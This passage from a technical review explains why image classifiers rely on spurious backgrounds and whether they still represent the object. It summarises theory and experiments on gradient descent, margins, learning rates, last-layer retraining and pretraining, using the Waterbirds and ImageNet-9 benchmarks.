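In that model, a single filter can detect the core feature. But to recognise a kind of bird, a network may have to combine several details that mean little separately. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied the simplest such case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and the remaining values are random. Neither of the first two values predicts the label on its own, but the third does.

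The network has two layers with ReLUs, and training adjusts both layers on fresh examples at every step. It is fully connected, so the result is about gradient descent and not about shared filters or pooling. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third value takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. A unit with a positive output weight adds to the score for $+1$, so it lowers the loss by responding when the third value is $+1$.
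2. The weight on the third value then grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule also grow exponentially, but from a base that is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase the network follows the third value on almost every input.
3. The last phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute little to the gradient. Growth of the spurious feature slows down, while learning of the XOR rule almost stops because its gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow.

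As $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. Without the third value, the same number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, would be enough to learn the XOR rule.

The theorem requires an extreme correlation. The minority's share, $1 - \alpha$, must shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so it vanishes as the inputs get longer. The first two phases do not need this assumption, but the third does. With a fixed minority share, the spurious feature cannot keep growing, because the minority examples push back harder as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the background alone gives a margin of $m$ to majority examples and $-m$ to minority examples. The two pushes balance when

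$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{m}} = \frac{1 - \alpha}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m = \log\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

which is 2.94 at $\alpha = 0.95$.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated how much this slows the learning of the core feature. At the balance point, the gradient weight is $1 - \alpha$ for a majority example and $\alpha$ for a minority example. The average weight is $\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, compared with 1/2 in an untrained network. The gradient for the core feature is therefore $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times its value in an untrained network. This factor is 0.96 at $\alpha = 0.6$, so a moderate correlation hardly delays the core feature. The delay grows sharply as the correlation becomes nearly perfect, with the factor falling to 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.95$ and 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.99$.

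Experiments in both papers show that the delay need not be permanent. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned the XOR rule if the minority was large enough. Qiu and colleagues found that a network with an unlimited supply of new examples fully learned the core feature even at $\alpha = 0.99$. In both cases, the network also kept the spurious feature.

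The delay may matter so much in practice because real datasets are finite. Waterbirds has only 240 minority images, few enough for a large network to memorise instead of learning more about birds. Still, the worst-group accuracies of 60% to 75% in Waterbirds are far above the zero in the two theorems, so the network evidently learns a good deal about birds from standard training when the background contradicts the label in 5% of the images.

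### What makes a background easy to learn

Gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which researchers often call *simplicity bias*. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues examined this bias in artificial datasets where the simplicity of each feature was known. They measured simplicity, according to Qiu and colleagues, by the number of straight segments in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A network could rely entirely on the simplest feature and ignore more complex ones that also predicted the label.

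The idea explains little if "simple" means only "what networks learn first". The word has no standard definition, and each group of researchers has chosen its own.

#### Noise compared with signal

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple feature as one that varies little compared with its strength. It models an image as the sum $v_c + v_s + \xi$ of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio is $R = \sigma / \|v\|$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise along that feature and $\|v\|$ is the feature's length.

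At the start of training, a two-layer fully connected network with a squared loss behaves almost like a linear model. The contribution of a class's core feature $v_c$ grows in proportion to $n_c \|v_c\|^2$, where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class. The contribution of a background feature $v_s$ grows in proportion to $\|v_s\|^2$ times the difference between the number of images in that class that contain the background and the number in the other class that do.

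For Waterbirds, the formula gives different results for the two backgrounds. Land appears with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442, and there are 3,682 landbirds in all. The land feature therefore grows faster than the landbird feature if its squared length is only 7% greater. For water, the difference is 873 and there are 1,113 waterbirds, so the water feature needs a squared length 27% greater than that of the waterbird feature.

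The noise-to-signal ratio becomes important slightly later, when the nearly linear model has converged. Yang and colleagues proved that for an image in a majority group, the core feature then contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the object's, the object contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1 or $-1$. The model gives more weight to the cleaner feature, as someone combining readings from two thermometers might favour the steadier one. Water fills much of a picture and looks similar in many photographs, while birds vary in species, posture and size, so the background plausibly has the lower ratio. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar, though, Yang and colleagues assume in this second theorem that the minority's share shrinks towards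 zero.

#### The same rule with fixed features

A network can learn the spurious feature first without developing new features. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) proved a similar result for networks that behave like their neural tangent kernel, the fixed-feature model that performed badly with clutter. If $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, the average margin is positive for every majority image and negative for every minority image for some time after training begins.

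The three conditions differ mainly in the power to which they raise the strengths. The table applies them to a core feature of strength 1 and a background of strength 1.5, with two classes of equal size. Where the number in the table is above 1, the network learns the background faster than the core feature.

| Analysis | Condition | $\alpha = 0.95$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | $\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^3$ | 3.04 | 0.675 |
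| Yang and colleagues, first steps | $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^2$ | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Fazla and Hashemi | $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$ | 1.35 | 0.30 |

The numbers are not strictly comparable because each paper defines strength differently. But all three analyses multiply the background's strength by $2\alpha - 1$, and in all three the background is stronger at 95% agreement but not at 60%.

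Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone or the background alone. The output rose much faster for the background alone than for the bird alone. This is direct evidence that a standard convolutional network learns the background first in this dataset, but it does not show which property of the background makes it easier to learn.

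#### Pairs of images with known difficulty

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested the role of difficulty by stacking two pictures into "domino" images, with the core feature below and the spurious feature above. Both features predicted the label perfectly in training, so correlation with the label could not explain any preference for one over the other.

They measured the difficulty of each kind of picture separately, by its *prediction depth*. At every layer of a network, they classified an image by the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the layer after which this classification no longer changes, so easy images have a low depth. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the dominoes and tested it with the upper picture blacked out. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

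| Core picture (mean depth) | Spurious picture (mean depth) | Accuracy on the core picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, with a white patch in one class (1.1) | 68.8% |

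The network ignored the spurious picture almost completely when it was harder than the core picture. When the spurious picture was easier, accuracy fell to chance in two of three cases and averaged 69% in the third, where the four training runs differed widely. Murali and colleagues conclude that spurious features do harm only if they are easier to learn than the core feature. This matches the conditions of Deng and colleagues, which at $\alpha = 1$ reduce to a comparison of the two strengths.

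How hard a shortcut is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues give the example of a shortcut based on position, which a fully connected network can learn but a network that ignores positions cannot, as with the stars and moons.

#### Spurious features as complex as the core feature

Qiu and colleagues got a less reassuring result with core and spurious features built from *parities*, which are products of several $+1$ and $-1$ values. They could set the complexity of each feature by choosing how many values its parity contained. The more values a parity contains, the longer gradient descent takes to learn it. With 100 inputs, adding two values to the product makes its gradient at the start of training about 100 times weaker, ignoring constants. The gradient for the spurious parity again contains the factor $2\alpha - 1$.

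Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. When training examples were limited, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree. Murali and colleagues measured final accuracy on a task where the core picture was easy enough for the network to learn almost perfectly. Qiu and colleagues measured training time, which can reveal interference that later disappears. The domino results also include no pair in which the core picture and the background are equally difficult. It is therefore safer to conclude that a harder background does little harm than to conclude that only an easier one does harm.

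A network can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time, rather than in two separate stages. This happened when Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple term helps the network learn the next one. How much the network learned of each feature depended on the features' complexity and on the strength of the correlation.

### The loss function and the learning rate

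Another explanation is based on the solution that training approaches rather than the order of learning. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument that Aahlad Puli and colleagues made in 2023. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins after the network classifies every training image correctly. In simple models this leads to the *maximum-margin* solution, which achieves a given margin on all training images with the smallest possible weights. Puli and colleagues argue that this solution uses spurious features.

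For example, suppose a linear classifier has to reach a margin of at least 1 on every image, and the core feature has a strength of 0.2. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 5, or 25 when squared. A background of strength 1 takes a weight of only 1, but it gives the minority images a margin of $-1$. Each minority image then needs 2 more units of margin, which the classifier can get by memorising something unique to that image. Memorising a noise pattern of length 2, for instance, adds 1 to the squared weight. With ten minority images, the background and the memorised patterns take a total squared weight of $1 + 10 = 11$, less than half of what the core feature takes. With 30 minority images they take 31, which is more than the core feature's 25.

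As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose a loss that favours equal margins instead of the largest ones. In the example, a classifier that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every image, but the margin varies if the classifier uses the background.

Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across many datasets and types of network. In one experiment, the colour of a digit predicted which digit it was in most training images. On test images without that link, accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by about 23 percentage points for a ResNet-18 and about 31 points for a ResNet-50. They considered only learning rates at which training remained stable, so the result does not mean that a higher rate is always better.

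One proposed explanation for the effect of a large learning rate is that it quickly increases the size of the network's outputs. Suppose the network follows the background, which predicts the wrong label for a minority of 5% of the images, and its margin is $k$ on majority images and $-k$ on minority images. At $k = 1$, the logistic loss is 0.31 for a majority image and 1.31 for a minority image, so the minority accounts for 18% of the total loss. At $k = 5$, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the minority accounts for 98%, so the next updates depend almost entirely on the images that contradict the background.

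This fits the balance point in the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar. At $\alpha = 0.95$, any margin above 2.94 makes the minority's push stronger than the majority's. Large steps can carry the network well past that point, after which the spurious feature shrinks. In support of their explanation, Barsbey and colleagues found that minority images' peak share of the loss during training predicted final accuracy very closely. This is a correlation across training runs, so other effects of the learning rate may contribute. For example, large steps also helped networks learn the thresholds that suppress clutter.

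Barsbey and colleagues found signs of the same effect with natural backgrounds. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, estimated how much each pixel influenced the prediction, and used a second network to mark the background. In networks trained at higher learning rates, a smaller share of the influence came from background pixels. CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the marked boundaries are probably rough.

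Puli and colleagues suggested a different reason why large learning rates might help, which is that they bring training closer to a solution with equal margins. If so, the losses on majority and minority images should become more similar. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite in two datasets, though the difference was slight in one. Their result is evidence against this explanation of the learning rate's effect, but it doesn't bear on the argument about maximum margins.

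### Does the start of training decide the outcome?

If an early lead produces dominance, then weakening the correlation at the start of training should protect a network later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained two convolutional networks in two stages. In the first stage, they varied how often the texture matched the object's class. In the second, the texture predicted the class very reliably. Test images combined an object from one class with the texture of another.

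| First-stage match between texture and class | Correct object after the first stage | Correct object after one more epoch with reliable textures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first stage made a clear difference, but a single epoch (one pass through the training images) with textures that reliably predicted the label removed most of that difference. After 48 epochs, every network chose the texture's class every time. Blurring or otherwise degrading the photographs in the first stage did not help if the texture still predicted the label.

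The benefit lasted longer in a simpler task with handwritten digits. After one epoch with reliable textures, a small convolutional network still recognised 63% of the digits if the first-stage match had been 25%, compared with 13% if it had been 75%. The textures in these experiments covered the objects, so backgrounds might behave somewhat differently. Deng and colleagues designed a training method that starts with balanced groups and adds majority images later, and it depends on the network keeping what it learned early.

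### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

The accounts of learning speed are largely compatible. They describe different networks and losses, but in each one a background gains an advantage from being easy to learn and from the majority group being larger than the minority group. A background may lose to the object if it is much easier to learn but only weakly correlated with the label, or if it is strongly correlated but hard to learn. In each account, the minority images also have a disproportionate effect, because they are what limits the spurious feature once the network has learned it.

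The two models differ on how the spurious feature's lead becomes dominance. In the model of Deng and colleagues, the squared growth produced by the cubic activation is enough. In the model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, growth is only exponential, and the spurious feature dominates because it starts higher and removes the loss that would have driven learning of the core feature. The second mechanism is probably more relevant to ordinary networks, which use ReLUs and the logistic loss, but its proof is for a fully connected network.

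The maximum-margin argument differs from all of them in what it predicts for long training. If the cause is learning speed, reliance on the background should be greatest early on and decline as long as the network still has minority images to learn from. If the cause is the loss function, a network trained on a finite dataset can keep the shortcut however long training continues. Under both explanations, more minority images should help even if their share stays at 5%, because they provide more evidence about the object and are harder to memorise. Fazla and Hashemi's Waterbirds experiment supports the speed explanation for the early part of training. It does not settle why errors remain at the end, and both causes may contribute.

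## Does a network that follows the background still represent the object?

When a network labels a gull in a forest "landbird", its representation (the list of numbers just before the last layer) may contain too little information about the bird. Or the representation may contain enough, but the last layer may give that information too little weight compared with information about the background.

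Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, $b$ for the bird and $s$ for the scene. $b$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the last layer classifies images by the sign of $b + 2s$, it mislabels every minority image, because $b$ and $s$ have opposite signs and $s$ has the larger weight. Changing the weight on $s$ from 2 to 0 corrects all of these errors. But if the representation contained only $s$, a gull and a woodpecker in the same forest would have the same representation, and no choice of last-layer weights could separate them.

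### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method that helps to distinguish these cases. They call it *deep feature reweighting*, and it has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on images whose backgrounds predict the label.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
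3. From a small set of other images, take every image in the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the other groups. In this balanced set, the background says nothing about the label.
4. Compute the frozen network's representation of each image, and fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
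5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the weights.

The representation doesn't change in steps 2 to 5, so any increase in worst-group accuracy must come from information it already contained. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new last layer relies less on the background, which usually predicts the correct class.

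The balanced set is too small to have taught the network much about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues used it to train every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. Refitting only the last layer on images from the original training set gave 90.2%, slightly less than refitting it on the balanced set. The network had probably memorised some of the original images, which would make their representations a poor guide to those of new images.

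### Testing birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background, without refitting the last layer.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
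|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Strengthening the link between bird and background lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 50 percentage points but hardly affected accuracy on images with grey backgrounds. Even the original last layer gave the bird enough weight to classify it correctly when there was no conflicting background.

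The last row complicates the use of worst-group accuracy as a measure of shortcuts. A network trained only on grey backgrounds can't have learned that water predicts waterbirds, yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained on the usual 95% version. Its errors more likely come from unfamiliar scenery acting as clutter.

For a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images, the score of a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The background need not contribute more to that sum than the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the label named the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone, because the network relied too much on the bird.

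They found a similar pattern with natural backgrounds. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. The resulting classifier was 92% accurate for objects on black backgrounds but 86% accurate for objects on random backgrounds. Fitting the last layer to a mixture of ordinary photographs and images with random backgrounds made the classifier rely less on the background, but slightly lowered its accuracy on the original photographs.

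### How much of this comes from pretraining?

All the Waterbirds networks above started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before refitting and 53.9% after it. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.7% with a new last layer and no other training on Waterbirds. Most of the information about birds in the usual experiment therefore probably comes from ImageNet. The 92.9% shows that training on Waterbirds preserved this information and added a little to it, but is weak evidence that a network can learn about birds from a dataset dominated by the shortcut.

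Experiments without pretraining test that more directly. In one, a small convolutional network had to sort coloured digits into five classes, each with a usual colour in the training images. Refitting used digits with random colours.

| Share of training digits with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
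| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The same network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated. As the two became more correlated, the network's answers deteriorated much faster than the shape information in its representation.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on domino images, which place one picture above another. The upper picture was a spurious 0 or 1. The lower picture determined the label and came from a harder pair of digits, two kinds of clothing, or the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. When the two pictures indicated the same class in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting recovered nearly the accuracy of a network trained on the lower pictures alone. When they always indicated the same class, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0%. Refitting then still gave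 high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

High accuracy after refitting doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature from the training labels. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the upper digits, then refitted its last layer to classify the lower pictures. It still reached 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Edges and curves that help to separate a 0 from a 1 evidently help with other shapes too. When the halves always agreed, the network trained on whole dominoes was clearly better than this control only for digits (99% compared with 92%). At 95% and 99% agreement, it was better for all three kinds of picture. The evidence that networks learn the core feature alongside a shortcut is therefore strongest when the training set contains at least a few minority images.

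### Training method and base model

If refitting shows what a representation contains, it can also show how specialised training methods improve worst-group accuracy. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared standard training with several such methods, including group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90% respectively.

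Nearly all of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore came from a better last layer. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method was more than one or two percentage points better than standard training after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features almost as well as possible.

The choice of base model mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. Training on Waterbirds raised refitted worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 92.9% for a pretrained ResNet-50, but only from 94% to 94.3% for a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method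 learns features.

They also fitted linear classifiers to predict the background instead of the bird. On a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, these classifiers had a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Across networks, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict. The representation of a typical Waterbirds network thus contains both the bird and background features.

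### When training makes the representation worse

Kirichenko and colleagues studied datasets in which the core feature almost always determines the recorded label. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied what happens when the core feature predicts the label less reliably, for example because some birds are mislabeled.

In their model, the label is a number. The core feature predicts it with an error of variance $\eta_c^2$, and in the training data the spurious feature predicts it with an independent error of variance $\eta_s^2$. Minimising the training loss gives more weight to the less noisy feature. The share of the weight that goes to the core feature is

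$$\rho = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

In new data, the spurious feature contains only its noise. In the simplest case, the representation is a single number that mixes the core and spurious features in the proportions $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. A new last layer can only rescale this number. Restoring the core feature to full strength means dividing by $\rho$, which leaves the spurious noise multiplied by $(1-\rho)/\rho = \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$.

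If $\eta_c = 1$ and $\eta_s = 2$, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. The spurious noise shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the squared error is 1.25 times the smallest possible. If the two noise levels are swapped, the core feature gets only 20% of the weight, the spurious noise becomes four times as large, and the squared error is five times the smallest possible. Rescaling by less would add less noise but leave the core feature too weak.

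A larger representation gives the last layer more features to use, but Ye, Zou and Zhang proved that the problem can remain in a two-layer linear network. If the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after refitting approaches at most $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the minimum. If the core feature is noisier, the error can stay far above the minimum however long training continues.

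They then tested the prediction on Waterbirds by giving some birds the wrong label while keeping the background's disagreement with the label at 5%. They compared a pretrained ResNet-50 before and after training on these images, refitting the last layer in both cases. With no added wrong labels, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% wrong labels, training lowered it by 5.5 points. Training already lowered accuracy at 6% wrong labels, just above the background's 5% disagreement rate.

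The loss must have come from damage to the representation, not from the wrong labels that the refitting images also had. The pretrained representation, refitted with the same noisy labels, stayed at about 93%, while the trained one fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Ye, Zou and Zhang divided the images only by background, not by both background and label.

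One remedy is to freeze some pretrained features before training the rest. With a quarter of the features frozen, accuracy at 10% noise was 92.4%. Refitting the last layer is therefore enough only if the earlier layers have kept the core feature, and wrong labels are one reason they may not have.

### Separate neurons for object and background

Refitting would be easiest if separate numbers in the representation described the object and the background. Qiu and colleagues found such a division in two-layer networks trained on their artificial parity and staircase tasks. Late in training, some neurons ("core neurons") had their largest weights on the core feature's inputs, and others ("spurious neurons") had theirs on the spurious feature's inputs. Almost all the spurious neurons remained spurious after the network had learned the core feature. Refitting the last layer worked mainly by reducing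 its weights on the spurious neurons relative to the core neurons.

In image tasks, it is harder to tell what a neuron responds to, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious feature. Very few neurons had large weights in both refits, which suggests a similar division. But a small overlap could also arise by chance if each refit used only a few neurons.

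LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same kind of split in simulations with ten hidden neurons. When the minority was large enough, some neurons had large weights for the XOR rule and small ones for the spurious value, and others had the reverse. More neurons learned the XOR rule as the minority grew. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. Qiu and colleagues assume the split in their theory rather than proving that it occurs.

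The loss function helps to explain why a network keeps its spurious neurons. Let the core neurons contribute a margin of $m_c$ to every image. The spurious neurons contribute $m_s$ to majority images and $-m_s$ to minority images. If the two features agree in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images, the average logistic loss is

$$\alpha \log\big(1 + e^{-(m_c + m_s)}\big) + (1-\alpha) \log\big(1 + e^{-(m_c - m_s)}\big)$$

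At $\alpha = 0.95$, before the network has learned the core feature ($m_c = 0$), this loss is lowest when $m_s = 2.94$. As $m_c$ grows, the best $m_s$ falls only towards half that value, about 1.47. Qiu and colleagues write that it would eventually reach zero, but their formula gives that result only when $\alpha = 1/2$. A network that confidently recognises the bird can therefore still lower its training loss by using the background. In a balanced set, $\alpha = 1/2$ and the best $m_s$ is zero for every $m_c$, so refitting on such a set removes the incentive.

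### Evidence from earlier layers

A network could also detect the object in its middle layers and lose that information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that this sometimes happens. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. For some networks, a poor result from refitting the last layer may therefore underestimate what the whole network represents.

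How a network is trained can also affect what its middle layers contain. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied how the singular values and vectors of weight matrices change during training. These describe the main directions in which a layer transforms its input. Yunis used this analysis to train networks in successive rounds with a constrained form of gradient descent, intended to make them learn more varied features. Classifiers attached to the middle layers extracted substantially less information about CIFAR photographs in early rounds than in late ones. This is evidence against assuming that the harder feature is always present and only needs more weight.

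In medical images, the layer at which a shortcut becomes visible depends on the kind of shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Some training sets contained an added shortcut that perfectly predicted the diagnosis, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. They then attached a linear classifier to each of several layers and measured its confidence by how far its output was from 0.5.

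With the noise shortcut, confidence was far higher than in a network trained on clean X-rays, even in the earliest layers, while with the square it was higher mostly in later layers. Noise is a simple pattern that early filters can detect anywhere, but recognising a small square probably takes several layers. Confidence doesn't measure whether signs of disease were still decodable, but all the networks did better on test images without the shortcuts, so they had evidently learned something besides the shortcut. For noise, some of the improvement may come from clearer images.

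### Why decodable does not mean used

A feature is *decodable* if some classifier can predict it from the network's activations. The network *uses* a feature if changing it changes the answer. A feature can be decodable but unused because the decoder has new weights, whereas the answer depends on the network's own. In the example with the numbers $b$ and $s$, the bird remains perfectly decodable if the last layer's weight on $b$ is zero, but the network then gives the same answer for a gull and a woodpecker. The coloured digits come close to this extreme. When colour and class were linked in 99.5% of the training images, the network got every image in its worst group wrong, although a new last layer could classify 80% of them correctly.

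Decoding experiments therefore show what the network could do if it were repaired. To find out how it behaves now, researchers have to change the object or the background and observe its predictions, as in the tests with grey backgrounds.

Bersch and colleagues looked for unused object information in individual predictions on ImageNet-OOC1k, their collection of objects pasted onto increasingly unrelated backgrounds. They studied a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, rather than a convolutional network. This model has a list of activations for each image patch and one for a *class token*, which gathers information from the patches and produces the final answer. The researchers compared each patch's activations with the weights for each class to see which class the patch supported at each layer.

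In an analysis of 75,000 images, the errors fell into two types. In "found-but-lost" errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong. In "no-detection" errors, few patches pointed to the correct object. Across the last layers, the patches in found-but-lost images increasingly favoured the object over the background, yet in the final layer the class token moved away from the object's class.

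When Bersch and colleagues used the patches to re-rank the possible answers, accuracy rose by up to 5.7 percentage points. The procedure corrected 9.4 found-but-lost errors for every correct answer it turned into an error. The gain may be smaller on new images, since they measured it on the same images they used to develop the procedure. No-detection errors accounted for most of the fall in accuracy as backgrounds became less related to the object, so most of that fall would remain even with better use of the patches. A convolutional network with average pooling has no class token that could lose the evidence in this way.

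## Do architecture, pretraining and scale reduce reliance on backgrounds?

Pretraining on a larger and more varied set of images makes networks much better at recognising objects on misleading backgrounds, and large networks benefit most. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate, because networks of different designs have usually also been trained on different data or with different settings. Adversarial training tends to increase reliance on backgrounds. Models trained on captioned images do very well on some background tests and badly on others.

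### Pretraining data

On ImageNet-9, the background gap was 6.0 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 points for one trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference, one being that narrow classes make a network rely on the object, since two species of bird may appear in the same scenery. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad ones and trained networks on the same images with 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels. The gap was 15.6 points with 9 labels and 13.3 with 144, and the narrow labels slightly lowered accuracy on unedited photographs.

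The other possible reason was the number of images. Increasing the training set 16-fold raised accuracy on every version of the test but hardly changed the gap.

Xiao and colleagues left open whether the images from ImageNet's other classes cause the difference. Some of those classes, such as "seashore", are scenery, and a network trained to classify scenery may treat a beach as evidence for "seashore" rather than for a bird. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the earlier finding that the ImageNet-trained network gained less from a matching background but did about equally well on a random one.

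Later experiments on Waterbirds show larger effects of pretraining. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) took networks pretrained on either ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million, and applied standard training on Waterbirds. The BiT networks in the table are ResNets, and the others are vision transformers.

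| Network | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy after ImageNet-1k | After ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 45 points. With ImageNet-21k, larger networks did better in both the BiT and transformer families. With ImageNet-1k, the largest of the three BiT networks did worst, and the base transformer did slightly worse than the small one. Adding parameters therefore seems to help only when there is enough pretraining data.

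These gains may come from better recognition of the birds, as with the more accurate networks on ImageNet-9, so they don't show that the networks learned to ignore scenery. ImageNet-21k has more images and many more classes, and Izmailov and colleagues point out that those classes include many of the species in Waterbirds.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared pretraining methods while keeping the architecture (ResNet-50) and the images (ImageNet-1k) the same. They judged the features by refitting the last layer. Pretraining with labels worked best, but three self-supervised methods, which use no labels, came close. On Waterbirds, a network that started from random weights did far worse. Pretraining on images therefore provides much of the benefit even without labels. None of these comparisons varies the number of images and the range of classes separately at the scale of ImageNet, so they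 do not explain the smaller gap on ImageNet-9.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

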